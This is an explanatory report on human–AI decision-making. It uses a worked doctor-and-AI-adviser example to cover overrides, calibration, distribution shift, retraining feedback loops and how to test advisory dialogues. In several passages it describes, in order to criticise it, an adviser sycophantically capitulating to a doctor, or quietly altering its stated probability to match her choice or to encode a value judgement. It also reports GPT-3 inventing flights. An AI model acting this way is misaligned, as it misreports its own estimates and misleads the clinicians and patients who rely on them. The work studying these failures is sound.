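Later studies attribute the loss to different causes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that a model's own earlier replies often confused it, and that deleting them restored part of its performance on arithmetic problems. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the loss to models misunderstanding what the user wants, and proposes a separate step that rewrites the conversation as one explicit instruction. Training also seems to reduce the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) observed drops of at least 31% in models without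 its training method, but the method recovered between 75% and 100% of the lost performance. It somewhat reduced the smallest model's performance on single messages.

Whenever the doctor adds a fact, an adviser could therefore put all the facts in a new list and work out its recommendation again without seeing its earlier answer. But Gemma overreacted most to opposition when its first answer was hidden, so the list should include the drug and how the doctor knows about it, but not that she disagreed or how often. None of these studies tested this combination. If a hospital has a statistical model of the two treatments, that model can do the calculation, and the language model only needs to extract the facts correctly.

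### Three replies to the doctor

Suppose the doctor reports the drug without explaining how she knows. The adviser can give in, apologising and recommending B; it can ignore her report and repeat that A has an 80% chance of being better; or it can explain how her report changes its estimate and what would change its recommendation. The third reply might read: "Your report lowers the chance that A is better from 80% to only about 60%, because reports like this are often mistaken. I still recommend A. If the packet or pharmacy record confirms the drug, the chance falls to 25% and I would recommend B. If it rules the drug out, the chance rises to about 90%."

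The following table shows the results if the doctor follows each reply and a check always settles whether the patient has started the drug.

| Reply | Right among the 312 patients with a report | Right among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulate | 124 | 736 |
| Stonewall | 188 | 800 |
| Explain and ask for a check | 260 | 872 |

The check confirms the drug for 144 patients, who receive B, and rules it out for 168, who receive A. Without the check, the third reply would lead to the same treatments as stonewalling, but it would give the doctor a more accurate probability, which matters for some patients. For example, a patient who considers wrongly receiving A three times as bad as wrongly receiving B should receive B at 60%, but the stonewalling adviser would leave his doctor thinking A was still the right choice.

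When the adviser simply gives in, it also gives the doctor a false impression of independent support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who shares a belief with a chatbot and receives examples chosen to fit it. If the user treats these as independent evidence, she becomes more certain without getting any closer to the truth, even if she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The doctor could likewise mistake the adviser's agreement for independent evidence if it now recommends B only because she reported the drug. The adviser should tell her that it changed its recommendation because of her report.

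The revised figure also needs a sound basis. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence a language model states mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns internally to possible answers better predict whether it is correct. The 60% in the example comes from stated error rates, which the doctor can question. She would have nothing to check if the model simply announced a drop from 80% to 60%.

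Presenting the case for both treatments may also help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two AI systems, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers made it defend each side equally often, so it was wrong half the time. A hospital's model should be right more often. Still, a doctor who reads only the case for A is less likely to notice its flaws.

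### Who should have the last word

The doctor may still choose B after the adviser has explained its 60%, and she may be right. That figure is an average over all similar reports, whether well founded or not, but she knows how she learned about the drug. If she read its name on the packet and didn't mention this, the correct figure for her patient is about 29%.

An AI adviser also has reasons other than accuracy to defer to the doctor. The patient's preferences affect how certain the choice has to be, and he has to live with the result. The doctor must also justify the treatment to him. The adviser can respect her decision by recording that she chose B, while keeping its estimate for A at 60%. If it lowered the figure to match her choice, a colleague who read the record later would wrongly think it had agreed with her.

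The main objection to giving people the final say is that they can use it badly, as most of the bail judges did. A patient who understands the choice may accept a worse chance of success for himself, but a defendant whom a judge wrongly detains has not agreed to bear the risk of her mistake, and neither have people harmed by someone she wrongly releases. A person's right to decide for himself is therefore a much weaker reason to give him the final say when others bear the harm.

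Harm to others can also change which treatment is better. Suppose the illness is contagious and wrongly choosing B would leave the patient infectious for longer. Wrongly receiving A does the patient 3 units of harm, and wrongly receiving B does 1. A is therefore the better choice only if the probability that it is the right treatment is above 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%, so at 60% he should have B. If wrongly choosing B also does 3 units of harm to other people, the threshold falls to 3 / (3 + 4), or about 43%, and A is the better choice at 60%.

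The calculation leaves open who may decide how much the harm to others counts. If the adviser quietly raised its figure for A to protect other people, it would present a value judgement as a medical fact, and the doctor could no longer trust its probabilities. It should keep the figure at 60% and describe the risk to others separately. If that risk is serious, the hospital can require a second person to approve an override, as the child-welfare hotline did. Unlike the adviser, a colleague can ask to see the packet. But requiring approval delays correct overrides and may discourage doctors from making them, so it makes most sense where a mistake could seriously harm people who have no say in the decision.

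## When circumstances have changed since the model was trained

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that should override a formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are rare, and the observer is right to expect the man to stay at home.

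When a man breaks his leg, the formula that predicts cinema visits still works for everyone else, and it will work for him again once his leg heals, so the injury doesn't show that the formula is out of date. If the cinema has closed, the formula will be wrong about everyone who used to go there. An adviser has to treat these situations differently, even though in both the first report comes from one person about one case.

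People also find real broken legs less often than the example might suggest. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies that compared people's predictions about health or behaviour with those of a formula. In most of them, the people had all the information the formula had, and more. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the people in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. In one early study, counsellors interviewed each student and saw questionnaires and several extra test scores before predicting the student's grades. A formula with two inputs predicted women's grades at least as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

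These studies mostly compare a person's judgement with a formula. They don't measure how well people do when they usually follow the formula and depart from it only for something like a broken leg. Still, extra information clearly isn't enough by itself. The broken leg is useful because anyone can see what it implies, which is seldom true of an impression from an interview.

### An exception or a lasting change

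Suppose a doctor has given treatment A to five patients this month, the model gave each an 80% chance of doing better on A than on B, and four of them would in fact have done better on B. If A is still better for 80% of such patients, the chance of exactly four out of five doing better on B is 0.64%. If A is now better for only 50%, the chance is 15.6%, or about 24 times as high. A doctor who had previously put the chance of such a change at 1% should now put it at about 20%, which is high enough to investigate but not yet to stop using A.

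If a second doctor's next five patients show the same result, the probability rises to about 86%. But the hospital must also count the doctors who don't complain, because with 100 doctors who each treat five patients, there is about an even chance that at least one will see four or more failures even when nothing has changed.

The doctor may also know why treatment A is failing, which often shows how many patients are affected. If the cause is a new drug the patient is taking, the problem is limited to that patient, but a new strain of the illness would affect everyone who catches it. The adviser can ask whether the same reason would apply to the next patient with the same record. If it would, the hospital should be told too.

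### The two treatments after a change

Now suppose that only 50% of the patients to whom the model gives an 80% chance of doing better on A still do better on it. As before, 5% of those who do better on A have recently started the drug, compared with 60% of those who do better on B.

| | Recently started the drug | Has not started it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| B is better | 300 | 200 | 500 |
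| Total | 325 | 675 | 1,000 |

A doctor who follows the old model is right for 500 of these patients. If she tells the model whether each patient has started the drug, it recommends B for the 325 who have and A for the other 675, and she is right for 775, or 77.5%. Sharing this fact added 8 percentage points before the change and now adds 27.5. It makes up for much of the model's error, although nobody has told the model that anything changed.

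The probabilities are still wrong, because the model starts from odds of 4 when the correct odds are 1.

| Patient | Model's figure for A with the drug fact | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Has started the drug | 25% | 8% |
| Has not started the drug | 90% | 70% |

This matters for the patient who considers wrongly receiving A three times as bad as wrongly receiving B, and who therefore needs to be at least 75% confident in A to choose it. If he has not started the drug, he would choose A based on the model's 90%, but B based on the correct 70%.

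Knowing whether a patient has started the drug is not always enough to make the right choice after circumstances change. If A is better for fewer than about 30% of patients overall, B is the better choice even for those who have not started the drug, but the old model would still recommend A for them.

If the 5% and 60% figures still hold, the model's starting odds are four times too high, and dividing all its odds by four corrects its estimates: 90% becomes about 70%, and 25% becomes about 8%. But those figures can change too, and a person's knowledge can go out of date just as a model can. Suppose the makers of A alter it so that the drug no longer interferes, and A is again better for 80% of patients, whether or not they have started the drug. A doctor who still chose B for the 160 patients on the drug would be right for 704 of 1,000 patients, compared with 800 if she ignored the drug.

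### When the doctor misjudges how past patients were treated

Changes in medical practice can mislead even a doctor who reasons perfectly. Many models predict a patient's outcome without taking his future treatment as an input, so their predictions reflect the treatment past patients had. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data received very little treatment, intensive treatment may extend his life. If they received the most intensive treatment available, it may be kinder to spare him that treatment.

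Nyberg and colleagues model a doctor who uses the prediction in two steps. She first treats it as evidence about how well the treatment works, and then decides on a dose. In their main simulation, survival in months is

12 − 0.1 × body weight + effect × dose + random variation

The true effect is one month per unit of the drug. The average patient in the training data weighs 80 and received 12 units, so the model predicts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months for someone of that weight. The doctor has to choose between 10 and 20 units. The extra 10 would add ten months, and she gives 20 only if she expects them to add more than five.

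A simplified calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the doctor knows everything in the formula except the effect. If she correctly believes that past patients received 12 units, she can infer an effect of (16 − 4) / 12 = 1 and choose the higher dose. The model helps her even if she previously thought the treatment hardly worked. But suppose the usual dose has risen since the model's training, and she assumes that past patients received 25 units. She then infers an effect of 12 / 25 = 0.48 and expects the extra 10 units to add only 4.8 months. She chooses the lower dose, so the patient loses ten months. If she had started with the correct belief about the effect and never seen the prediction, she would have chosen the higher dose.

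In the simulations, the doctor is unsure of both the effect and the past doses, and revises both beliefs when she sees the model's prediction. Again, the predictions correct a wrong belief about the effect when her other beliefs are right, but if she is wrong about past dosing, patients can end up worse off than if she had never seen the predictions. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because calibration concerns outcomes under the old doses, which don't determine what a different dose would do.

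The simulations use artificial data, simple linear relationships and a single prediction, so they show that this harm is possible but not how common it is. The remedy takes little effort either way. An adviser can state which treatments the patients in its training data received and when. In a conversation, it can also ask the doctor what she assumes about those treatments.

### What happened when people overrode forecasts

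Most of the field evidence on overrides under changing conditions comes from demand forecasting. Planners in many companies can adjust a computer's forecast, and later sales give a good indication of which forecast was closer. The results are mixed at best. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023) examined six sets of forecasts from several industries and found that planners' changes improved accuracy only about half the time. Downward adjustments generally did better than upward ones.

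Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied planners who could adjust AI forecasts for a large European grocery retailer. Across 30 million forecasts, the planners' interventions did not improve accuracy on average, partly because of optimism, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked.

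These averages include adjustments that were not based on new information. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) point out that planners also adjust forecasts for other reasons. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a company whose managers overrode 48% of a model's stocking recommendations in one product category. Almost four fifths of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistaken. They also failed to intervene in about 10% of decisions where they might have improved on the model. The managers' judgement appeared more valuable when they relied on information missing from the historical data.

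*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which also uses data from a large retailer, finds that managers can improve forecasts by overriding them when there is little historical data or the environment is very uncertain. Managers can make forecasts worse when they respond to pressure from others or to poorly designed incentives. A manager therefore has a better reason to intervene when a product is new or the market suddenly changes than when a sales team wants a higher number.

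Letting people correct a system's inputs may work better than letting them replace its outputs. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a field experiment at a spare-parts chain in which merchants could override the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm, while the algorithm still decided how much to stock. This raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The experiment also confirmed that a more accurate forecast doesn't always produce more profit, so a company that evaluates overrides by forecast accuracy alone can misjudge their value.

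A sudden change also affects how people respond to the model. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Managers reacted more strongly to errors from AI than to those from a traditional system, and made larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly. AI is likely to perform poorly after a sudden change, so a company should expect some corrections to go too far.

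#### The pandemic

The coronavirus pandemic changed demand so abruptly that sales records became misleading. If a shop had 100 packets of flour and 300 customers wanted one, the system recorded sales of 100. Staff could see the empty shelf, but the sales figures used to train a model left out the 200 customers who went without. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) warns against discarding all data from before the pandemic. It recommends dividing the history into a normal period, periods of panic buying and the steadier period that followed, then deciding how much of each to use in training. It also suggests that people help estimate inputs such as the number of customers and the growth rate.

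*Predicting Consumer Demand in an Unpredictable World*, the consultancy Bain's account of its own work, gives examples for and against relying on local staff. In one, a baked-goods company's algorithm predicted that demand would rise on national holidays. The company's field representatives knew that state fairs, fishing tournaments and minor-league baseball games mattered more in some places, and adding these events greatly improved the forecasts. In another, a forecasting tool with a "panic index" built from social media was more accurate than the sales representatives' earlier estimates of demand.

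Direct measurements of how accurate people's overrides were during the pandemic are hard to find. The available evidence supports asking people for facts more than it supports letting them set the final number.

### Learning from recorded reasons

If the system doesn't keep the doctor's reason after the conversation ends, the next doctor has to discover the same change again. It should therefore record the model's output, her choice, her reason, how she knows it and, later, the outcome. Schechtman and colleagues recommend that studies of student advising keep the algorithm's outputs together with the advisers' descriptions of how they used them. Without the original output, nobody can later tell whether an adviser departed from it.

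Language models can make such records easier to produce and use. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that planners often do not document their adjustments, and proposes that an AI agent revise forecasts through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. In a hospital, a language model could recognise that "new tablets from the chemist" and the drug's brand name refer to the same thing, so an analyst can count them together.

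The record should include the person's adjustment as well as the conclusion. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a proposal to give the prediction algorithm the person's adjustment for private information instead of the complete forecast. In the two-treatment example, the doctor's conclusion of 25% combines information about the drug with the model's old estimate of 80%, so it is wrong once A is better for only half of the patients. The doctor's adjustment, a factor of 1/12, is still correct. Multiplying the new odds of 1 by this factor gives odds of 1/12, which is a probability of about 8%.

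The hospital can then look for reasons that have become more common. After the change, doctors report the drug for 325 of every 1,000 patients instead of 160. The increase is a useful warning, but it isn't enough to establish what happened, since doctors elsewhere may be prescribing the drug more often. The hospital has to check outcomes, including those of patients for whom nobody overrode the model. A is now better for 70% of the patients who have not started the drug, down from 90%, and the hospital would miss this if it reviewed only the overrides.

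If the outcomes confirm a change, recalibrating the model is quicker than retraining it. Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its probabilities, for example by dividing the odds by four, so the hospital needs to estimate only one number. With 100 recent patients for whom it knows the better treatment, the hospital could usually estimate the new 50% to within ten percentage points. Retraining takes more data but is necessary if the relationships between the inputs and the outcome have changed. When the same fact keeps coming up, the hospital should also add a field for it, so that it is no longer private information.

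When people know something an algorithm does not, it is sometimes better to let them make the decision that depends on it and have the algorithm work from their choice. Drawing on a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that buyers could choose which products to carry, since they may know how well these are likely to sell, and that the algorithm could then distribute the stock among the stores.

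Corrections also have to end at the right time. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) notes that an override stays fixed while the system's forecast keeps changing. It recommends comparing the errors of the two, and reapplying rules every week to remove overrides once the system has caught up. A doctor can also keep correcting a model for too long. Suppose she has learned to divide the model's odds by four, and the hospital then recalibrates the model without telling her. For a patient who has not started the drug, she would turn the correct 70% into 37% and wrongly choose B.

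### How slowly a system learns without reasons

A system that never receives reasons has to learn by trial and error. Bordt and von Luxburg describe this as a game between two players who share a goal. In each round, the machine recommends an action, the person chooses one, and both see the chosen action and a reward between 0 and 1. The machine never sees the person's private information. Each player has a list of possible rules, and regret is the gap between the reward they earn and what the best pair of rules would have earned.

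Even if there are only two actions and the person always responds to recommendations in the same way, some situations make the machine's expected regret at least

c × √(T × N)

where T is the number of decisions, N is the number of rules the machine could use and c is a constant. In the proof, the person's private information determines which recommendations would lead her to the right action in that round. The machine learns whether the one it gave worked, but nothing about the others. It is in the position of a gambler in front of N slot machines, who learns about a machine only by playing it. If it knew her private information and how she uses it, it could work out after each round how every other rule would have done.

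The same lower bound applies when both players have the same facts but the machine has no information about how the person turns a recommendation into an action. A doctor who reports the drug therefore helps more if she also explains how it affected her choice.

Bordt and von Luxburg also give a strategy that comes close to this limit. The person tells the machine which of its rules to use in each round. She picks at random, but favours rules that have worked well in combination with her own. If there are K actions and she has M rules, expected regret is at most

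√(2 × T × K × N × ln(N × M))

For two treatments, a million decisions and 1,000 rules on the doctor's side, this gives the following guaranteed upper limits on the average loss of accuracy per decision.

| Rules the machine could use | Doctor chooses the machine's rule | Both share all information and know each other's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 23.5 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |

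A hospital that cannot collect reasons should therefore compare only a few candidates, such as the old model, a recalibrated version and one trained on recent patients. Bordt and von Luxburg note that researchers already do something similar when they develop a few models from past data and test which works best with people. They also acknowledge that no person could carry out the strategy's calculations, and that such experiments on patients are often unacceptable outside a controlled study.

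The upper bound holds even if an opponent chooses the cases and rewards, so it covers changing circumstances. But it compares the players with the best single pair of rules for the whole period. If the old model is best for the first half and the recalibrated one for the second, the bound does not guarantee a timely switch. The hospital should restart the comparison when it has good evidence of a change.

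### Retraining on decisions the model has influenced

Retraining can make an outdated model worse if the new data reflect its own advice. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes "auto-induced distribution shift", in which a model changes the data it will later learn from. A system that recommends certain items gives people more opportunities to choose them, which changes the preferences that appear in its data. Each round of retraining can increase the shift.

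Suppose the hospital retrains its model to predict which treatment doctors choose. After the change, half of the doctors use the drug fact correctly and choose A for 67.5% of patients. The other half always follow the old model and choose A for everyone. Together, the doctors choose A for about 84% of patients, so the retrained model gives A a probability of 84%, although A is better for only 50% of patients. If the higher figure persuades half of the doctors who use the drug fact to follow the model instead, the next version will give A 92%. The rising probability mainly reflects doctors' reliance on the model, though it looks like growing certainty about A.

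Training on outcomes avoids this mistake, but the hospital usually sees only the outcome of the treatment a patient received. Suppose every doctor considers whether the patient has started the drug, and the hospital can judge whether A was right only for patients who received it. A was right for 475 of these 675 patients, so the new model estimates a 70% chance that A is right for everyone with this record. That figure is already raised by the doctors' use of the drug information, because they avoided giving A to most of the patients for whom it would have failed. If a doctor then reports that her next patient has not started the drug, the system counts that fact a second time and raises the estimate from 70% to 85%.

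The recorded reasons can also show which patients had started the drug, so that the system applies the 70% figure only to the others. The system still needs data on how patients on the drug would do on A, but none of them receives A any more. Doctors could assign treatments to a few patients at random, but this is hard to justify when one treatment is clearly better. Even among 100 patients who have not started the drug, for whom the choice is less clear, random assignment would produce about 20 fewer correct choices than giving them all A.

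Differences between doctors can provide some of the missing information without an experiment. The doctors who ignore the drug still give A to patients who have started it, and if patients reach doctors more or less by chance, these patients' results show how A performs for people on the drug. Angelova and colleagues used the same kind of variation among bail judges. The variation among doctors disappears once they all follow the same advice, so a hospital should collect this evidence before asking them to.

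## Testing the dialogue and limiting the harm it does

A hospital whose doctors discuss cases with an AI needs to know whether these discussions lead to better treatment than simpler advice would. It can test this with written cases, fixing the right answers in advance. The tester splits the facts of each case, giving the AI the patient's record and telling the doctor about the drug. The tester can also give both of them a few of the same facts, such as the blood test, to see whether anyone counts them twice.

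Suppose the test has 1,000 patients. The model correctly gives A an 80% chance of being better for half of them and a 20% chance for the other half. As before, 5% of the patients who do better on A and 60% of those who do better on B have started the drug, whatever their record shows. The table gives the result that perfect reasoning would achieve in each condition.

| Condition | Best possible share of right decisions |
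|---|---|
| Doctor alone, who knows about the drug but has not seen the record | 77.5% |
| AI alone, with the record only | 80% |
| Doctor with one-way advice | 84% |
| Doctor and AI in conversation | 84% |
| One decision-maker with all the facts | 84% |

The last row is the upper limit, so the conversation can add at most four points to what the AI achieves alone. One-way advice has the same limit, because a doctor who sees the model's probability and knows about the drug can combine the two herself. The conversation is worth the effort only if real doctors get closer to 84% with it than with the advice alone. A test that compared the conversation only with the unaided doctor could show a gain of 6.5 points that a printed probability would also have produced.

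The drug changes the best choice for only 80 of the 1,000 patients, those who have started it although their record favours A. Taking the drug into account raises accuracy among them from 25% to 75%, as in the original example. By the usual statistical standards, a test on all kinds of patients would need about 1,400 decisions in each condition to detect the difference between 80% and 84%. A test on only patients like these 80 would need fewer than 20, but it would exaggerate the overall benefit and miss any harm to the other 920. The tester can include extra patients like these 80 in the full test, then weight the results to match how often such patients normally occur.

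In one of their dialogue tasks, Lin and colleagues kept only games in which the best score with pooled information was at least 1.25 times the best either player could reach alone. That filter is sensible for comparing assistants, but it means the scores don't show how often a conversation is needed.

*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) formally classifies tasks by how much communication they need. One player has to give the answer, and every message has a maximum length. A task is at level 0 if that player can succeed without help, at level 1 if one message from the partner is enough, and at level 2 if the player must first send a message to get a useful reply. The two-treatment task is at level 1 when the doctor decides and the AI's message is "80%". It is at level 2 when the AI makes the recommendation and the doctor knows fifty things about the patient, because she cannot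 fit them all into a short message and the AI must first ask about the drug. Only tasks at level 2 or above can show that an exchange was necessary.

A tester can also vary what the parties may say. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) compares language models that can both share facts and ask for them with models that can exchange nothing. A hospital could let one group of doctors only answer the AI's questions and let another also volunteer facts, then see in which group the drug comes up more often.

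### Finding the step that fails

For every case, the tester should record whether the fact came up, whether the AI used it, and whether the doctor's final decision improved, because a disappointing result alone doesn't show what to repair.

Suppose the drug should change the recommendation from A to B for 100 test patients. The doctor mentions it for 70 of them, the AI then switches to B for 56, and the doctor chooses B for 42 of those 56. Better questions could help with the 30 patients for whom the doctor doesn't mention the drug. For another 14, the AI learns about the drug but doesn't change its advice, and for the last 14 it gives the right advice but doesn't persuade the doctor. The doctor may also choose B when the AI still recommends A, and the tester should count those cases separately.

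These counts don't show what the AI would have done with the fact in the 30 cases where it never heard it. The tester can find out by rerunning those cases and giving the AI the fact directly. If it still recommends A, better questions alone won't help.

### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual decisions change. In the following invented example, doctors decide on 100 cases before and after a conversation with one of two AI advisers.

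| | Cautious adviser | Forceful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 68 | 50 |
| Right before, wrong after | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong before, right after | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong before and after | 28 | 10 |
| Total right before | 70 | 70 |
| Total right after | 70 | 70 |

The forceful adviser spoils 20 of the 70 correct answers (29%) and corrects 20 of the 30 wrong ones (67%). The cautious adviser spoils 3% of the correct answers and corrects 7% of the wrong ones. Neither changes total accuracy, because each spoils as many answers as it corrects. If the hospital could keep the forceful adviser's corrections and prevent the damage, accuracy would rise to 90%. Doing the same with the cautious adviser would improve accuracy only slightly, since it does little harm to begin with.

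The rate of spoiled answers should be calculated from the cases doctors first got right, and the rate of corrected answers from the cases they first got wrong, because the adviser's net effect depends on how good the doctors are. If doctors who were right in 90 of 100 cases used the forceful adviser and the two rates stayed the same, it would spoil about 26 answers and correct about 7, lowering their accuracy to 71%. A test with inexperienced doctors can therefore make an adviser look harmless when it would seriously damage experts' work.

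To count these changes, the tester has to record the doctor's answer before the conversation, which can affect what she does next. The veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer first were less willing to accept the AI's findings afterwards. The tester can avoid this problem by comparing doctors who use the AI with a separate group who don't, but that shows only the net change. People also change their minds without any advice, so one group should answer twice with no AI in between. If that group also changes 2 of its 70 correct answers to wrong ones, the cautious adviser probably didn't cause the 2 in the table.

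### Early tests of decision dialogues

In 2023, Lin and colleagues published DialOp, a set of tasks that score a conversation by the quality of the decision it leads to. They first had pairs of people do the tasks, which produced 409 dialogues.

| Task | Who knows what | Human pairs' reward, as a share of the maximum | Average messages | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign eight reviewers to eight papers | Each player sees about 40% of the scores for how well reviewers fit papers | About 90% | 18 | 169 |
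| Plan a visit to three places in a city | The assistant has a database of places, and the user has preferences and a budget | About 90% | 9 | 142 |
| Book flights for two people who want to arrive together | The assistant sees flights and work calendars, and each traveller also has private appointments | Close to 100% | 11 | 119 |

In the reviewer task, the maximum is the best assignment someone with both players' knowledge could find, so it serves as the pooled ceiling. The researchers multiplied each player's scores by a different hidden constant, so the players could not just read out their numbers, but they could still say that one reviewer suited a paper much better than another. A typical pair took about eight minutes.

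Lin and colleagues then put GPT-3 in the assistant's role for 77 dialogues with 13 people. It earned lower rewards on average than human assistants did, although the dialogues were longer. When GPT-3 played both roles, rewards fell further and the dialogues grew even longer, perhaps because the human partners had been making up for some of its failures. GPT-3 asked general questions, such as whether the user had any other preferences, and sometimes invented flights. It could also ignore a plain statement that a traveller couldn't fly on Friday.

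To distinguish poor conversation from poor use of information, the researchers gave GPT-3 a complete human dialogue without the final proposal. It still failed at the reviewer task, which required turning the discussion into an assignment. In the city task, it did better when it received more of the human dialogue, but still much worse than the human pairs. People had already brought out the relevant facts, so poor questions from GPT-3 can't explain this part of the shortfall. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the same procedure would work with a current model and recorded conversations between doctors.

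### Newer games with private information

Eisenstein and colleagues tested later models by having each play with a copy of itself. In one of their five games, each player sees one position from the same chess game, and together they must work out which position came first. In others, one player describes a picture for the other to find, or the two answer a question about a pair of images when each can see only one. Images and tables are hard to describe in a few words, so the players cannot tell each other everything they know.

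Each player could use 128 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, split across 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns should raise accuracy if interaction helps, and should never reduce it, because the players could always send their two-turn messages in smaller pieces.

In most cases, accuracy stayed flat or fell when the models were allowed more turns. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before replying, it answered 61.5% of questions about a pair of images correctly with two turns and 58.8% with 16. Without this reasoning, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. Every model became worse at finding the described picture, mainly because the players stopped too early. In one version, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, even though the instructions encouraged it to continue until it was sure.

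In one game, more turns helped mostly by giving the players more guesses. The two players each had a list of people and had to find the one person on both lists. They succeeded more often with more turns, but so did a simple program that proposed a random person on each turn. With 16 turns, the program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. A hospital should check for a similar effect, since a long conversation also gives the AI more chances to name the right diagnosis by luck.

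In an earlier study, people playing a similar picture game succeeded 86–91% of the time and used only about 60 words per game between them. The models did worse, but the comparison is rough. The people had more pictures to choose from, but no word limit, and a matching picture always existed.

The models' failures don't seem to come from giving in to each other. In the chess game, one player sometimes suggested an answer before committing to it. When the partner accepted the suggestion, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% across all its games. This is mildly reassuring, though an insistent doctor is a very different partner from a copy of the same model. The main results also come from models released by 2025. Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends, but the strongest current models may do better.

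### When software plays the person

Testing with doctors is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user, as in the tests of how well models ask questions. Another reason to simulate users, given in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, is that records of past conversations can't show what a user would have said if the assistant had asked a different question, while a simulated user can answer both versions.

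Simulated users tend to be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models tended to give complete information early, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course after the assistant's mistakes, whereas people objected. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with the models than with people. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably imitate people better.

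This is a serious flaw in a test of private information, because if the simulated doctor mentions the drug in her first message, the tester will never find out whether the AI would have asked. The study of people who consulted a chatbot about their symptoms found the same problem, with simulated patients getting much better answers than real ones. Simulated users also rate the assistant too highly. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18% of the scale.

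Simulated users can make an assistant look worse on some tasks and better on others, so a tester can't correct for the errors by subtracting a fixed amount. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted 18 shopping tasks by how often an assistant succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. On tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them. Bad luck in the five attempts may explain part of the first difference, but it wouldn't explain the second, because the assistant's average with this simulated user was above 60%.

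The measured success rate also depends on the simulator. Replacing one simulated user with another raised the same assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were less accurate for the second group.

Developers also train assistants with simulated users, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's later work with people. An assistant that practises with users who volunteer everything is less likely to learn to ask questions. In private-information games, the models play as themselves, so they don't have to imitate people, but the games therefore can't show how well an assistant would work with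 a doctor. Simulations are an inexpensive way to find faults, but the final comparison between conversation and one-way advice requires human participants.

### A limit on the harm an adviser can do

A test before launch shows how often the AI spoils correct answers, but the rate may change later. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, propose a way to control it during use. The doctor names a set of answers she considers plausible, and the AI replies with a set of its own. Counterfactual harm occurs when the right answer is in her set but the AI leaves it out. In the version with a single exchange, the AI has to meet two requirements:

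chance that the AI's set omits the right answer, given that the doctor's set contains it ≤ ε

chance that the AI's set contains the right answer, given that the doctor's set omits it ≥ 1 − δ

Noorani and colleagues call the second requirement complementarity, but they use the word more narrowly than usual. An AI can meet the requirement without the pair doing better than either the person or the AI alone, so "recovery" is a clearer name for it here.

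An AI could meet both requirements by listing every possible answer, but that would be useless, so the researchers look for the smallest sets of answers that meet them. They show that the best method uses two thresholds, one for answers the doctor proposed and another for the rest. For example, the AI might keep the doctor's diagnoses if it considers them at least 5% likely, and add others only if it considers them at least 20% likely.

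| Diagnosis | AI's probability | Did the doctor propose it? | Is it in the AI's set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Bronchitis | 25% | No | Yes |
| Asthma | 12% | No | No |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| Heart failure | 5% | No | No |

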